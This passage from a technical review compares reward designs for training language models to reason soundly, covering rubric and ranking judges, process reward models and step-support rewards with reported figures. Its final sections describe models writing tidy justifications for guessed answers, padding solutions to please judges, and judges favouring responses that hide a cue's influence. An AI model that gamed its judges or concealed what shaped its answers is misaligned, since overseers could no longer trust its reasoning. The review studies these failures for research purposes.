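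A judge can also score a whole response without a rubric or a reference answer. In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) score each response for the model's confidence, for how relevant the reasoning is to the question, sources and answer, and for coherence. When they used the score to choose among responses from Llama-3.1-8B on a preference benchmark, 78.6% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 67.2% for a random choice. Coherence accounted for nearly all of this gain, and choosing by confidence alone was slightly worse than choosing at random. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was less than one point.

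### More problems solved soundly

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with the answer reward and once with the rubric reward. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. They measured Verified Pass@N, which works like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning.

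The model trained with rubrics did better on all four benchmarks at every N, by both the plain and the verified measure. The table gives the results for 1,024 attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The plain figures are calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward | Plain Pass@1024 (%) | Verified Pass@1024 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57.9 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Rubric | 83.9 | 62.6 | 21.3 |

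The verified figure more than doubled, from 8 problems to about 19. The gap between the plain and verified figures shrank by only a third, because the rubric-trained model also reached the correct answer on many more problems. It had at least one accepted solution for 75% of the problems it solved by the plain measure, compared with 46% for the other model.

The remaining gap of 21.3 points represents about six problems. For each of these, the model found the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, but Gemini accepted none of the solutions. The correct answers could be lucky guesses, which are likely with so many attempts, remembered answers, or sound solutions that Gemini wrongly rejected. A problem doesn't count toward the gap if Gemini accepts even one solution, even if every other correct answer to it came from a shortcut, so the gap doesn't measure the share of correct answers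 that have flawed reasoning.

### How the judge's mistakes affect the figures

To test Gemini as a judge, Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts on 859 correct answers with those of human annotators.

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: sound | 462 | 93 | 555 |
| People: flawed | 9 | 295 | 304 |
| Total | 471 | 388 | 859 |

People marked 304 solutions as flawed, or 35%, while Gemini marked 388, or 45%. Gemini missed only 3% of the flawed solutions but rejected 17% of the sound ones, so 93 of its rejections, almost a quarter, were wrong. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini "makes very few spurious accusations", which doesn't fit these numbers. Their precision figure of 98.1% is the share of accepted solutions that are sound, and it doesn't measure how often rejections were correct. The annotators may have overlooked flaws in some of the 93 solutions,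 but they could also have marked some sound solutions as flawed.

If these error rates hold elsewhere, we can calculate what Gemini would report for any true share of flawed answers:

reported share = 0.17 + 0.80 × true share

If all of a model's correct answers were sound, such a judge would still flag flaws in 17% of them. If training lowered the true share of correct answers with flaws from 30% to 10%, the reported share would fall from 41% to 25%. The judge therefore overstates the rate of flaws when they are uncommon, and makes improvements look smaller than they are.

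Gemini rarely accepts a flawed solution, but this error matters more when a model makes many attempts. Suppose a model attempts one problem 50 times and every solution is flawed but reaches the correct answer. If Gemini accepts 3% of flawed solutions and its errors are independent, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one, and the problem then counts as solved. These errors probably didn't favor the rubric-trained model, because in the human sample Gemini accepted one of that model's 153 flawed solutions and eight of the other model's 152.

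The same sample gives a less flattering picture of the rubric reward. Both models had four attempts at each question.

| Reward | Correct answers | Sound, according to people | Flawed, according to people | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

(The rows add up to 860 because the breakdown by model contains one more flawed solution than the overall table.) With the rubric reward, the model produced about a fifth more sound solutions and the same number of flawed ones. So the flawed share fell, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

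These counts seem to conflict with the paper's most striking result, a 71% fall in miracle steps from 175 to 50. In the same analysis, neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. But Mang and colleagues left out every flawed solution to which Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because they reasoned that a rubric reward can't correct those. The 71% fall therefore applies to miracle steps that a rubric can detect. An increasing share of the remaining flawed solutions may satisfy the rubric.

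Even so, the kinds of flaw changed for the better, which the human totals don't show. In one question, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six repetitions the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. The answer-trained model treated each of the three movements as a full repetition, so it reversed the process only twice. Its answer was correct only because any two repetitions return a point to where it was. The rubric-trained model proved this property, used it to get the answer and then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary check. Both solutions count as flawed, although the rubric-trained model's error didn't affect its answer.

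The rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. Mang and colleagues argue that it wasn't padding them to please the judge, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes. A better test would compare length with the small judge's score among solutions to the same problem.

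### One score for many steps

A score for the whole solution raises or lowers the probability of every step together, including wrong steps in solutions that score well and right steps in solutions that score badly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how common such steps are in about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. They found that 18.2% of steps were wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 49.9% were right in solutions with wrong answers. Exactly half of the 388 solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step.

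A graded score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A solution with nine good steps and one bad one may earn 0.8 instead of 1, and if 0.8 is above the expected reward, the bad step still becomes more likely. Rubric points can also encourage the wrong behavior. In one model trained with a whole-response rubric reward, 48.1% of rollouts on AIME 2025 got caught in loops of self-correction.

Xie and colleagues have the judge assign each rubric item to a step. They compare each step's points with those of the same-numbered step in other rollouts, and add the result to the ordinary answer advantage for that step's tokens only. This raised average accuracy by 3.57 points over the whole-response rubric reward and cut looping to 26.5%. The share of rollouts with a correct answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The comparison is rough, though, because step 3 of an algebraic solution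 may have little in common with step 3 of a geometric one.

### Ranking the correct solutions

Jia and colleagues keep one score per solution but make it relative. A checker first separates correct answers from wrong ones. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, then reads all the correct rollouts for the question together and sorts them into tiers, looking for gaps, contradictions, invalid assumptions and errors in calculation. It may put several rollouts in one tier. If K rollouts are correct, each gets a raw score of

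(number ranked lower + ½ × number tied with it) / (K − 1)

Subtracting the average raw score gives the ranking reward, which the trainer adds to the answer reward of 1. Wrong rollouts earn 0.

The table applies this rule to a group of eight rollouts, four of them correct. The judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last.

| Rollout | Raw score | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage, answer only | Advantage with ranking |
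|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 = 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1 | +1.79 |
| B | (1 + ½)/3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.89 |
| C | (1 + ½)/3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.89 |
| D | 0/3 = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Each wrong rollout | – | – | 0 | −1 | −0.89 |

The ranking only redistributes reward among the correct rollouts. Raw scores always average 0.5, so the total reward stays the same, and a generous judge can't raise the whole group's reward. A correct rollout that ranks last without a tie always earns 0.5, while the group's average reward equals its share of correct answers. Training therefore makes the weakest correct solution less likely only when more than half of the group is correct.

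On questions that the model always answers correctly, an answer reward gives no signal, but the ranking still does. If A, B, C and D were the whole group, their advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The method helps less on hard questions, where Ding and colleagues found flawed correct answers most common. If only one rollout is correct, there is no other correct rollout to rank it against, so its ranking reward is zero and a lucky guess keeps its full advantage. If several correct rollouts use the same shortcut, the judge should rank them equally, which also leaves their advantages unchanged.

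### Correct answers that the reasoning contradicts

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Their main measure, reliability-conditioned accuracy, counts a correct answer only if it matches the conclusion of the reasoning. For example, it excludes a case where a model derives X = −11 and then gives the correct answer, 10. Subtracting this measure from ordinary accuracy gives the share of all questions where the answer is correct but doesn't match the reasoning's conclusion.

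| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reliability-conditioned accuracy (%) | Correct but inconsistent (points) | As a share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Answer reward | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| With process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| With separate judging | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Training on the answer alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose by only 0.1 points. That share peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then declined while accuracy kept rising. Using the process reward model prevented most of the inconsistency but also most of the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores became inaccurate once the trained model's writing no longer resembled the reward model's training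 examples.

On the 510 open-ended questions, the answer-trained and ranking-trained models each got 228 right, but the answer-trained model's reasoning contradicted 16 of its correct answers, compared with only 2 for the ranking-trained model. On multiple-choice questions, the answer-trained model was correct but inconsistent 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the ranking-trained model. The answer-trained model's inconsistency often came from reasoning to one option and then choosing another.

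Answer-only training seems to cause more inconsistency in some cases than in others. In a separate comparison on the same image questions, it left 3.0 points of correct but inconsistent answers, about half the figure in the table. When Jia and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school arithmetic problems, accuracy on the image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0% and correct but inconsistent answers fell from 1.9 to 1.2 points. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the cause is unclear, but an answer reward evidently doesn't always make reasoning less consistent.

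The measure also covers only part of what the ranking judge looks for. A solution can contain an invalid step and still end with the answer its reasoning leads to. Jia and colleagues don't report how many solutions with correct answers contained invalid steps before or after training, so their results show that consistency improved but not that soundness did.

### Why ranking may work better than separate scores

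When a judge scores eight rollouts separately, it may apply a slightly different standard each time, and it may give nearly all of them the same score. If it scores four correct solutions 0.85, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, the best earns only 0.1 more than the worst, and random variation could easily reverse their order. Ranking them as in the example above widens that difference to 1. A judge that reads all the solutions together can also more easily detect when one skips a step that the others work out, and it needs one call instead of eight.

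To test stability, Jia and colleagues repeated both kinds of judging four times on the same rollouts for 500 questions. The reward's variance was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with ranking. Part of this difference may be automatic, because wrong rollouts always get a ranking reward of zero, while their separate scores can change between runs. The formula for turning ranks into rewards made little difference. Reliability-conditioned accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 54.7% across four formulas, all above the 52.3% for separate judging.

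However, the two methods differ in more than ranking. Separate judging rewards good reasoning even when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer with a reasoning score of 0.9 earns almost as much as a correct guess with a reasoning score of 0. The ranking judge also sees the reference answer, while the instructions for separate judging don't include it. A fairer test would give absolute scores only to correct rollouts and show both judges the reference answer.

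Ranking's advantage over separate judging is also mostly in accuracy. On the 2,500 questions, it produced about 52 more correct answers and only about 8 fewer that were correct but inconsistent. Either kind of judging removes most of the inconsistency that the answer reward introduces. But neither judge is given the image, so a rollout with an invented observation and valid reasoning from it can still get the highest reward.

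## Scoring each step for support

Scoring each step separately avoids rewarding faulty steps along with valid ones. Researchers were testing such rewards before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained models at DeepMind on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and had people check every step of solutions that reached the correct answer. They reported that the share of correct answers with a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

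These two figures come from very different systems. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which earlier researchers had only prompted with a few examples. The 3.4% comes from a 70-billion-parameter model that Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model also picked its best solution from 96 attempts. That reward model had learned only from whether final answers were right, not from labels on steps. In their conclusion, Uesato and colleagues attribute the 3.4% to a method without reinforcement learning, but their results list that method at 3.5%.

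The table is a fairer comparison because every row uses the same 70-billion-parameter model, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts. The low end of each range counts only errors that both human raters reported, and the high end counts errors that either one reported.

| Starting point | Reinforcement learning rewards | Reasoning errors in correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
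| A few examples | Correct answers | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| A few examples | Score from a model trained on answers | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Human solutions | Nothing (no reinforcement learning) | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | Correct answers | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Human solutions | Score from a model trained on answers | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Human solutions | Score from a model trained on labelled steps | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

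Changing the reward made a sizeable difference to reasoning errors only in models that had not learned from human solutions, and even there the ranges overlap. It had no visible effect in the other models.

A reward model trained on answers still improved the steps. After each step, it had to predict whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where faulty steps more often lead to highly rated results. Faulty steps can lead to right answers in mathematics too. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six face masks by two and got the right answer, 12.

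### How credit reaches the words of a step

When each step is scored, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. To normalise each score, the trainer subtracts the average of all step scores in the group and divides the result by their standard deviation, as He, Mu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*.

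Suppose the three steps of one solution score 1, 0 and 1, and those of another score 1, 1 and 0. After normalising, a valid step counts as +0.71 and a faulty one as −1.41. The second step of the first solution is faulty and gets −1.41 + 0.71 ≈ −0.71. The second step of the other solution is valid but also gets −0.71, because the step after it is faulty. Summing makes sense if an earlier step causes a later mistake, but it also penalises earlier steps that had nothing to do with the mistake.

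The sum also rewards padding, since every extra valid step adds to the advantage of all the tokens before it. He and colleagues therefore merge consecutive steps with the same verdict into one "thought" and score it once, so ten valid steps in a row earn no more than one. For correct answers, they make the step rewards larger as the model's success rate on the question rises, which leaves the model freer to experiment on hard questions. The judge looks for places where the model corrects its own mistake, then traces each mistake back to its source and marks the steps in between. It counts the correction as valid, so that training doesn't discourage self-correction.

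With 1,070 training problems, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by 6.67 points, or two problems out of 30. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.32 points from 700 problems and 5.98 from 1,800. These results measure accuracy and training speed, so they don't show whether the models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning less often.

### Using step scores to choose rollouts

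*Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROF, a method that uses step scores to select rollouts rather than adding them to the reward. (The search-agent study described earlier has the same main title.) Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts and the trainer wants to keep 8. A process reward model scores the steps, and the trainer averages the scores for each rollout. The trainer then keeps the four correct answers with the highest averages and four wrong answers, and applies GRPO with the answer reward alone. One version of PROF picks the wrong answers at random, and another picks those with the lowest step scores.

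Ye and colleagues tested the filter on 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude, used as the judge, flagged flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lower step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed about 50%, so the filter is useful but far from precise. By these figures, it also discards about 44% of the sound responses, and about 18% of the responses it keeps are still flawed.

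Discarding a guess neither encourages nor discourages it. If only 3 of the 16 rollouts are correct, PROF keeps all three, including any lucky guess, because it is designed to balance right and wrong answers. The filter therefore doesn't remove lucky guesses on training questions that the model rarely answers correctly. Even so, accuracy improved most on the hardest test problems.

The table compares PROF with adding the average step score to the answer reward. It gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

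| Model | Answer reward | Step scores added to reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the scores to the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. Their responses became longer, with repetitive steps that raised the average score. Ding and colleagues had found that a model rewarded for its proportion of good steps learned to skip difficult steps instead.

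PROF improved reasoning less than one would expect from the filtering figures. After training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of correct test answers from the model trained on the answer reward and 6% of those from the PROF model. Ordinary training may therefore account for most of the fall from 26% before training, although the two measurements may not cover the same questions. Ding and colleagues, however, found that the flawed share stayed near 30% during ordinary training. The two studies used different models, problems and judges, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

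### Adding the share of supported steps

The *GRACE* experiments added step scores to the reward in much the same way, but with better results. Models answered questions from supplied text. A step counts as supported if each of its claims is stated in the text or follows validly from it, so support combines grounding with soundness. A true claim can therefore be unsupported. In one example, a model had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but relied on its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which the passages did not mention.

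Such cases are common in the benchmark's test set, where 49.5% of responses with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. The researchers chose responses for this set that their judge models had disagreed on.

The reward in *GRACE* is

R = answer + share of supported steps

with a deduction of 1 if the response lacks numbered steps or a final answer. The answer term gives partial credit for overlapping words. A Qwen3-4B model, fine-tuned on about 30,000 labelled steps, decides whether each step is supported. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, and two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, judged the results.

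| Model size | Training | Answer score, logic questions | Answer score, multi-document questions | Supported steps (%), Qwen judge | Supported steps (%), Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | With step reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
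| 4B | With step reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | With step reward | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training on the answer alone reduced support in the smallest and largest models but slightly increased it in the 4-billion-parameter one. Adding the step reward improved every figure over the answer reward alone. For the smallest model, support rose by 11.0 points as scored by the Qwen judge and 9.3 as scored by the Gemma judge. The gains were only 1.0 and 0.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 3.0 and 2.3 for the largest.

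The two judges agree closely, but they are not independent of the reward, because Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model were among the three judges that labelled the reward model's training data. The scores also average over steps in both right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether correct answers with unsupported steps became rarer. A model can raise this average by restating the passage, much as Ye and colleagues' models padded their solutions.

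Adding step scores helped here but did harm in mathematics, and one likely reason is that the checkers differed. The *GRACE* checker had been trained on responses to the same kinds of question and only had to compare each step with a supplied text. Ye and colleagues used a ready-made reward model that had to assess competition mathematics. That model had been trained on Qwen solutions, and it did the most harm to Llama, whose writing differs most from them.

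The *GRACE* reward can also penalize useful reasoning. In one response, a model misread a legal principle in its first step, noticed the mistake in the second and answered correctly. The reward counts the first step as unsupported, so this response scores lower than one that never shows the mistake.

### Two methods called FaithRL

Two unrelated methods from 2026 share the name FaithRL. The one by Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) scales each step's credit according to whether the annotated evidence supports it. If a rollout has a positive advantage, supported steps get the full advantage and unsupported steps get a fraction α of it. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get the fraction α. The best results came with α = 0, where the unsupported steps of a lucky guess earn no credit.

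The method also changes the answer reward. Some questions can't be answered from the documents, and the right response to those is "I don't know". If the untrained model answers a share x of questions correctly and a share y wrongly, a right answer scores +y, a wrong one scores −x and an unnecessary "I don't know" scores 0. On MuSiQue, the set of questions used for training, Qwen2.5-7B started with x = 0.592 and y = 0.163. With those values, answering brings a positive reward on average only if the model is more than 78% likely to be right, so most guesses would have a negative expected reward.

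The table separates the two changes, using averages over three sets of questions for the same model.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| With changed answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| With step scaling | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| With both | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The changed answer reward alone accounts for most of the fall in wrong answers. Step scaling alone reduced the number of correct answers, but it helped when combined with the changed reward. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while it barely changed under the answer reward. This share covers both right and wrong answers and is measured by the criterion that training rewards, so it is weaker evidence about lucky guesses than it looks.

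Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, cut the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence. The model then writes a new continuation from the supported beginning, and training uses both versions. If the original version has an advantage of −1 and the new one +1, the updates to the shared beginning roughly cancel, and training favors the new ending over the old. If the original reached the right answer by a lucky guess and the new version is also right, this contrast disappears.

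A second reward gives 1 to each supported sentence and −1 to each unsupported one when the answer is right. It gives less to supported sentences that keep repeating an earlier point, to discourage padding. When the answer is wrong, every word gets −1.

Nie and colleagues are unusual in reporting support separately for correct answers. Qwen3-32B, which was not used in the reward, judged each sentence of the reasoning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

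| Model | Unsupported sentences when right, before and after (%) | Unsupported sentences when wrong, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.0 and 7.5 | 40.6 and 13.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 and 5.4 | 19.7 and 11.5 |

This is fairly good evidence that correct answers came with better-supported reasoning. In the first model, most of the benefit came from resampling. Without it, the share of answers that the text supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's 66.2%. However, the answer-only baseline was weak, since it was less accurate than the untrained model.

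The researchers also tested whether unsupported sentences do any harm when the answer is right. For each example, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions based on such sentences, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. The two untrained models failed 59% and 49% of these questions, but the rates are probably lower in typical cases because the questions were selected for difficulty.

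### When the steps are sound but the answer is wrong

An answer reward penalizes the correct counts in the third rollout about the cups along with the faulty addition. Gui and colleagues report similar failures in Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, it failed to reach the right answer in 27% of the responses in which it had used all the evidence it needed.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) scores each sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it, then adds the average score to the answer reward. The trainer also changes a negative advantage to positive for supported sentences and a positive advantage to negative for contradicted ones, so a supported sentence is rewarded even when the rest of the rollout is penalized.

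The table shows several designs applied to the four rollouts about the cups, assuming that the checker accepts the correct counts, rejects the faulty addition and marks the guesses' claims as neither supported nor contradicted. A positive number means that training makes the words more likely.

| Design | Lucky guess: "cups often come in fives" | Third rollout: correct counts | Third rollout: faulty addition |
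|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| *GRACE* | +0.12 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Li and Ng | +0.22 | +0.65 | −0.65 |
| Gui and colleagues, α = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Nie et al. would give −1 to all three pieces of text before comparing rollouts. When a solution is wrong, He et al. penalize only the steps that the model carries into its final answer. This avoids penalizing abandoned attempts, but here it would penalize the correct counts, because the model used them.

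Rewarding supported steps in wrong answers is most useful when every rollout is wrong. The answer reward then gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Gui and colleagues' method scales that advantage, so the model learns nothing from the question. Li and Ng's method can still encourage the better-supported attempts, but a model can collect this reward by repeating facts from the text without getting closer to the answer.

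The evidence on Li and Ng's method is mixed. In their own tests, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0% to 83.0% at telling factual answers from false ones, and the method outperformed GRPO with the answer reward. When Gui and colleagues used the method to train the instruction-tuned version of this model, it answered 66.0% of questions correctly, compared with 82.8% after training with the answer reward and 67.8% without training. Gui and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result fits the worry that a model can get too much reward from supported steps alone.

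It seems safer not to penalize supported steps by default, and to reward them only when no rollout answers the question correctly. This choice may matter less than how training treats correct answers. Ye and colleagues' model did better when they used step scores to filter only the correct rollouts than when they filtered only the wrong ones.

### Small models, model judges and short texts

All the recent designs were tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may have less to gain. In the *GRACE* test set, 23.8% of steps were unsupported in responses from models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, compared with 43.7% for models with 7 to 14 billion. The step reward also helped the smallest *GRACE* model far more than the other two.

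The recent studies also rely on models to judge the reasoning. On the hand-labelled *GRACE* test set, the two judges used in the training experiments had F1 scores of 74.6 and 77.5 for detecting unsupported steps. The test responses were chosen to be difficult, so the judges may do better on ordinary ones. In mathematics, process reward models can also give high scores to wrong steps. Human judgement is imperfect too, as raters can disagree about whether reasoning contains an error. For one of Uesato and colleagues' models, the error rate was 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

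Support is easiest to check when the evidence is short and complete. In *GRACE*, the typical logic question comes with 128 words of text and the typical multi-document question with about 1,560. Li and Ng limited prompts to 2,048 tokens, as did Nie and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues used datasets that already identify the evidence for each answer. With a large codebase or a long legal file, a checker would first have to find the relevant passage, and would penalize a supported step if it missed that passage.

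## The case that extra terms change the text more than the reasoning

Most of the gains in soundness and support described so far are higher scores that one model gave to another model's writing. Sceptics accept the scores but argue that a model may learn to write reasoning that the judging model scores highly and still guess as often as before.

### The argument and the terms that escape it

The argument has four premises:

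1. The judge sees what the model wrote, not the computation that produced the answer.
2. A model can reach its answer in one way, such as guessing, and write reasoning that describes another.
3. Judges make mistakes, so they accept some reasoning that is invalid or untrue.
4. Training makes whatever scores well more common, including justifications written to fit a guess and flawed reasoning that the judge accepts.

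If all four hold, the reasoning score can rise while the model keeps guessing. If some rollouts happen to combine a guess with a tidy justification, and the judge scores them highly, training will produce more of them, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

Premise 2 is about models, so no choice of reward makes it false. Auxiliary terms differ in whether the other premises apply to them.

| Auxiliary term | Premises it escapes | Reason |
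|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotated boxes, times or documents | 3 | A program compares the location with an annotation |
| Attention to annotated moments, as in *CogniRoute* | 1 and 3 | The score uses the model's internal weights and an annotation |
| Judge's score for soundness, grounding or consistency | None | The judge reads the text and can misjudge it |
| Step scores from a process reward model | None | The reward model also reads the text and can misjudge it |
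| Measured effect of the reasoning on an answer | 1 | The score depends on how a model behaves with the reasoning |

Premises 1 and 2 would hold even if the judge never made a mistake. Suppose a model guesses that the photograph shows five cups, then writes that it counted three red cups and two blue ones. A model that had counted carefully could write the same text, so a judge that sees only the text and the photograph must give both the same score. But a true description is hard to write without looking. Five cups in two colours can divide in four ways, so a model that also guessed the division would be right only a quarter of the time.

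An accurate judge makes it even harder to justify a guess in mathematics. A model that can write a complete, valid derivation after guessing the answer can solve the problem, so the guess matters less. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest where a convincing justification takes little knowledge, as in a choice between two options, or where judges make many mistakes.

### Judges that prefer the tidier account

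Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rates responses that reveal an embarrassing influence on the answer. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored option B, and kept the cases where the cue changed a model's answer. For each case, they sampled the model ten more times to find two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o scored each response on its own, on a scale from 0 to 10.

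One question asks which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is the Mississippian culture, but the cue, a professor's suggestion, points to the Hohokam. One response concludes that Mississippian fits best, then defers to the professor. The other falsely asserts that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. In Chua and Evans's illustration, the response that admits deferring scores 0 and the other scores 9.

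Excluding ties, the response that did not admit the influence scored higher in 63% of pairs from a Gemini reasoning model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen one. An answer reward would have scored both responses in a pair equally. Choosing the shorter response also favored the one without the admission, in 69% of cases for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82% for Qwen. A length penalty could therefore discourage such admissions even without a judge.

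Chua and Evans suggest that a judge may mistake an honest admission for a fabrication because it doesn't know that the cue changed the answer. They had no access to the reward models that developers use, so they substituted GPT-4o and asked it to favor responses for following the user's instructions, not for being sound. Some of the prompts told the model not to let the cue bias it, which made an admission look like disobedience. But the judge's preference for responses without an admission remained strong with the professor cue, which came with no such instruction.

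Most of the changed answers were also wrong, so a reward that counts reasoning only when the answer is correct would have given nothing to either response in most of these pairs. The result still matters when the cue points to the right answer, because the response with the invented justification would then score higher. A consistency judge might make this worse, since the honest response argues for one option and then chooses another.

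The same study offers some indirect support for answer-only rewards. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it changed the answer, compared with 7% for the corresponding model without reasoning training. Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models that score the whole response removes such admissions, while training with answer rewards does not. But the models differ in other ways. A Llama model that had only learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses described the influence 48% of the time, so a model can learn to do this without being rewarded for correct answers. The models almost never admitted changing an answer because the user had asked "Are you sure?"

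### Wrong steps that process reward models accept

Scoring steps separately does not help if the scorer rates incorrect steps as correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges on PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with labelled steps.

| Judge | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8 | 4.5 |
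| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3 | 4.6 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 17.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1 | 47.8 |

If the Qwen model accepted every correct step, it would accept a solution with one wrong step 69% of the time. If its errors were also independent, it would accept a solution with three wrong steps about a third of the time. GenPRM-7B accepts far fewer wrong steps but rejects almost half of the correct ones, so it would often penalize sound reasoning.

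Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of solutions with labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a failed solution usually starts with several correct steps. The usual training method scores each step on its own, so a reward model can reduce its average error by leaning towards "correct" on ambiguous steps.

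To show why accepting wrong steps is so harmful, they analyse a judge that picks one solution from a large sample. Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct, and the judge accepts every correct solution and a share α of the others. With enough samples, the probability of picking a correct solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If p is 0.3 and α is 0.69, this is 38%, and drawing more samples can't raise it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrongly rejecting solutions only slows the search, while wrongly accepting them limits its success. This holds only for a judge that never accepts a wrong solution. If the judge also rejects a share β of correct solutions, the limit becomes

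p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

so rejecting correct solutions lowers it too.

Their correction, PRISM, trains the reward model on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution. One step in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, and the loss is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

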